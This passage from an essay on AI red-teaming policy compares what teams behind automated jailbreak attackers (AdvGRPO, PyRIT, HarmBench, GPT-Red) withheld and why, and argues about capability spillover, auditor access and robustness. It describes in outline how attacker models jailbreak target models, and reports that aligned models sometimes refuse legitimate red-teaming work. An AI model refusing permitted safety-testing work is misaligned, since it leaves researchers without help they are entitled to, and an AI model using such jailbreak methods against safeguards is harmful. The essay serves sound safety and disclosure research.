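| AdvGRPO | Method, settings and edited examples | Parts of successful attacks | Avoiding the spread of harmful content |
| NVIDIA's attacker | Method, prompts and examples | Parts of a malware example | Tools help developers on balance |
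| PyRIT | The framework | None stated | Helping professionals find risks |
| HarmBench | Behaviours and test procedure | None stated | Developing attacks and defences together |
| 2025 competition | Scenarios and 95 attacks | Most attacks | One template worked on many models |
| Dreadnode | Method and complete harmful replies | None stated | Awareness and demonstration |

In these cases, every stated reason for holding something back concerns misuse, not capability spillover. The same is true of the older decisions about GPT-2 and GPT-3, except that OpenAI also gave a commercial reason for keeping GPT-3 behind an API.

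The nearest exception is HarmBench's safety questionnaire, in which Mazeika and colleagues conceded that automated red-teaming tools could also search for failures on standard tasks. They considered this spillover when they released the benchmark, but it didn't lead them to withhold anything.

Red-teamers may rarely mention spillover because they borrowed most of their general methods and so have little to protect. Misuse is also easier to picture, since anyone can imagine a thief using a working attack. Companies may also already keep their best training software and tasks secret for competitive reasons, which would limit spillover to rivals even if no one gave spillover as the reason. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

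A team that considers only misuse may publish work that advances general capabilities. It will rightly hold back new attacks, which have almost no use in capability training, but it may publish a cheaper way to train two models together because criminals can't afford to run it. Later, once developers have fixed the weaknesses that an old attacker exploited, the misuse risk falls and the team may decide to release the whole project. Any general-purpose improvement in the training code would still be as useful to capability teams as before, unless they had already caught up. Somebody should therefore assess capability spillover separately before each release, even if there usually isn't much.

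### The cost of secrecy for small developers and auditors

Secrecy can leave smaller developers with less secure models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same defender against two attackers, the stronger attacker produced the more robust defender:

| Attacker used in training | Successful HarmBench attacks | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless jailbreak-like requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
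| 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% |

Each row comes from a single training run, and the more robust defender also refused more harmless requests. But if the pattern holds for larger models, a company without access to a strong attacker will find it hard to make its models as robust as those of a company that has its own strong attacker.

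Auditors have a different problem, because a weak attacker can make a system look safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor makes 500 independent attempts with an attacker that succeeds once in 1,000 tries. The auditor has a 61% chance of finding nothing. A private attacker that succeeds twice in every 100 tries would almost certainly find a failure in the same number of attempts. A clean report from the auditor would therefore mostly reflect the weakness of the auditor's attacker, rather than the safety of the system.

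Outsiders also lack the models that laboratories use to build attackers. In some experiments, Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse requests the way a public model would. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that highly aligned public models sometimes refuse to help with legitimate red-teaming because they treat the goal as harmful. Dreadnode chose Kimi for this reason. An outside auditor may therefore have to use a model that will not refuse, even if a more capable one is available.

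These drawbacks don't justify publishing GPT-Red's weights, because criminals would benefit as much as auditors and would also gain many of GPT-5.5's capabilities. But OpenAI could run GPT-Red on other developers' systems at their request, as the competition's organisers offer to do with their benchmark. Each developer would get a report and the successful attacks on its own model. This would add hardly any spillover, because nobody outside OpenAI would receive GPT-Red's weights or training software.

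The main difficulty is trust. A small company might not want to give a competitor access to an unreleased model, and an auditor who has to ask OpenAI to run the tests can't be fully independent when auditing OpenAI's own system. A government institute could run the attacker instead, in a secure facility that neither company controls. It would still need other attackers, because none of the 18 methods that Mazeika and colleagues compared worked well against every model, and GPT-Red is weak at some kinds of attack, such as those that take several messages.
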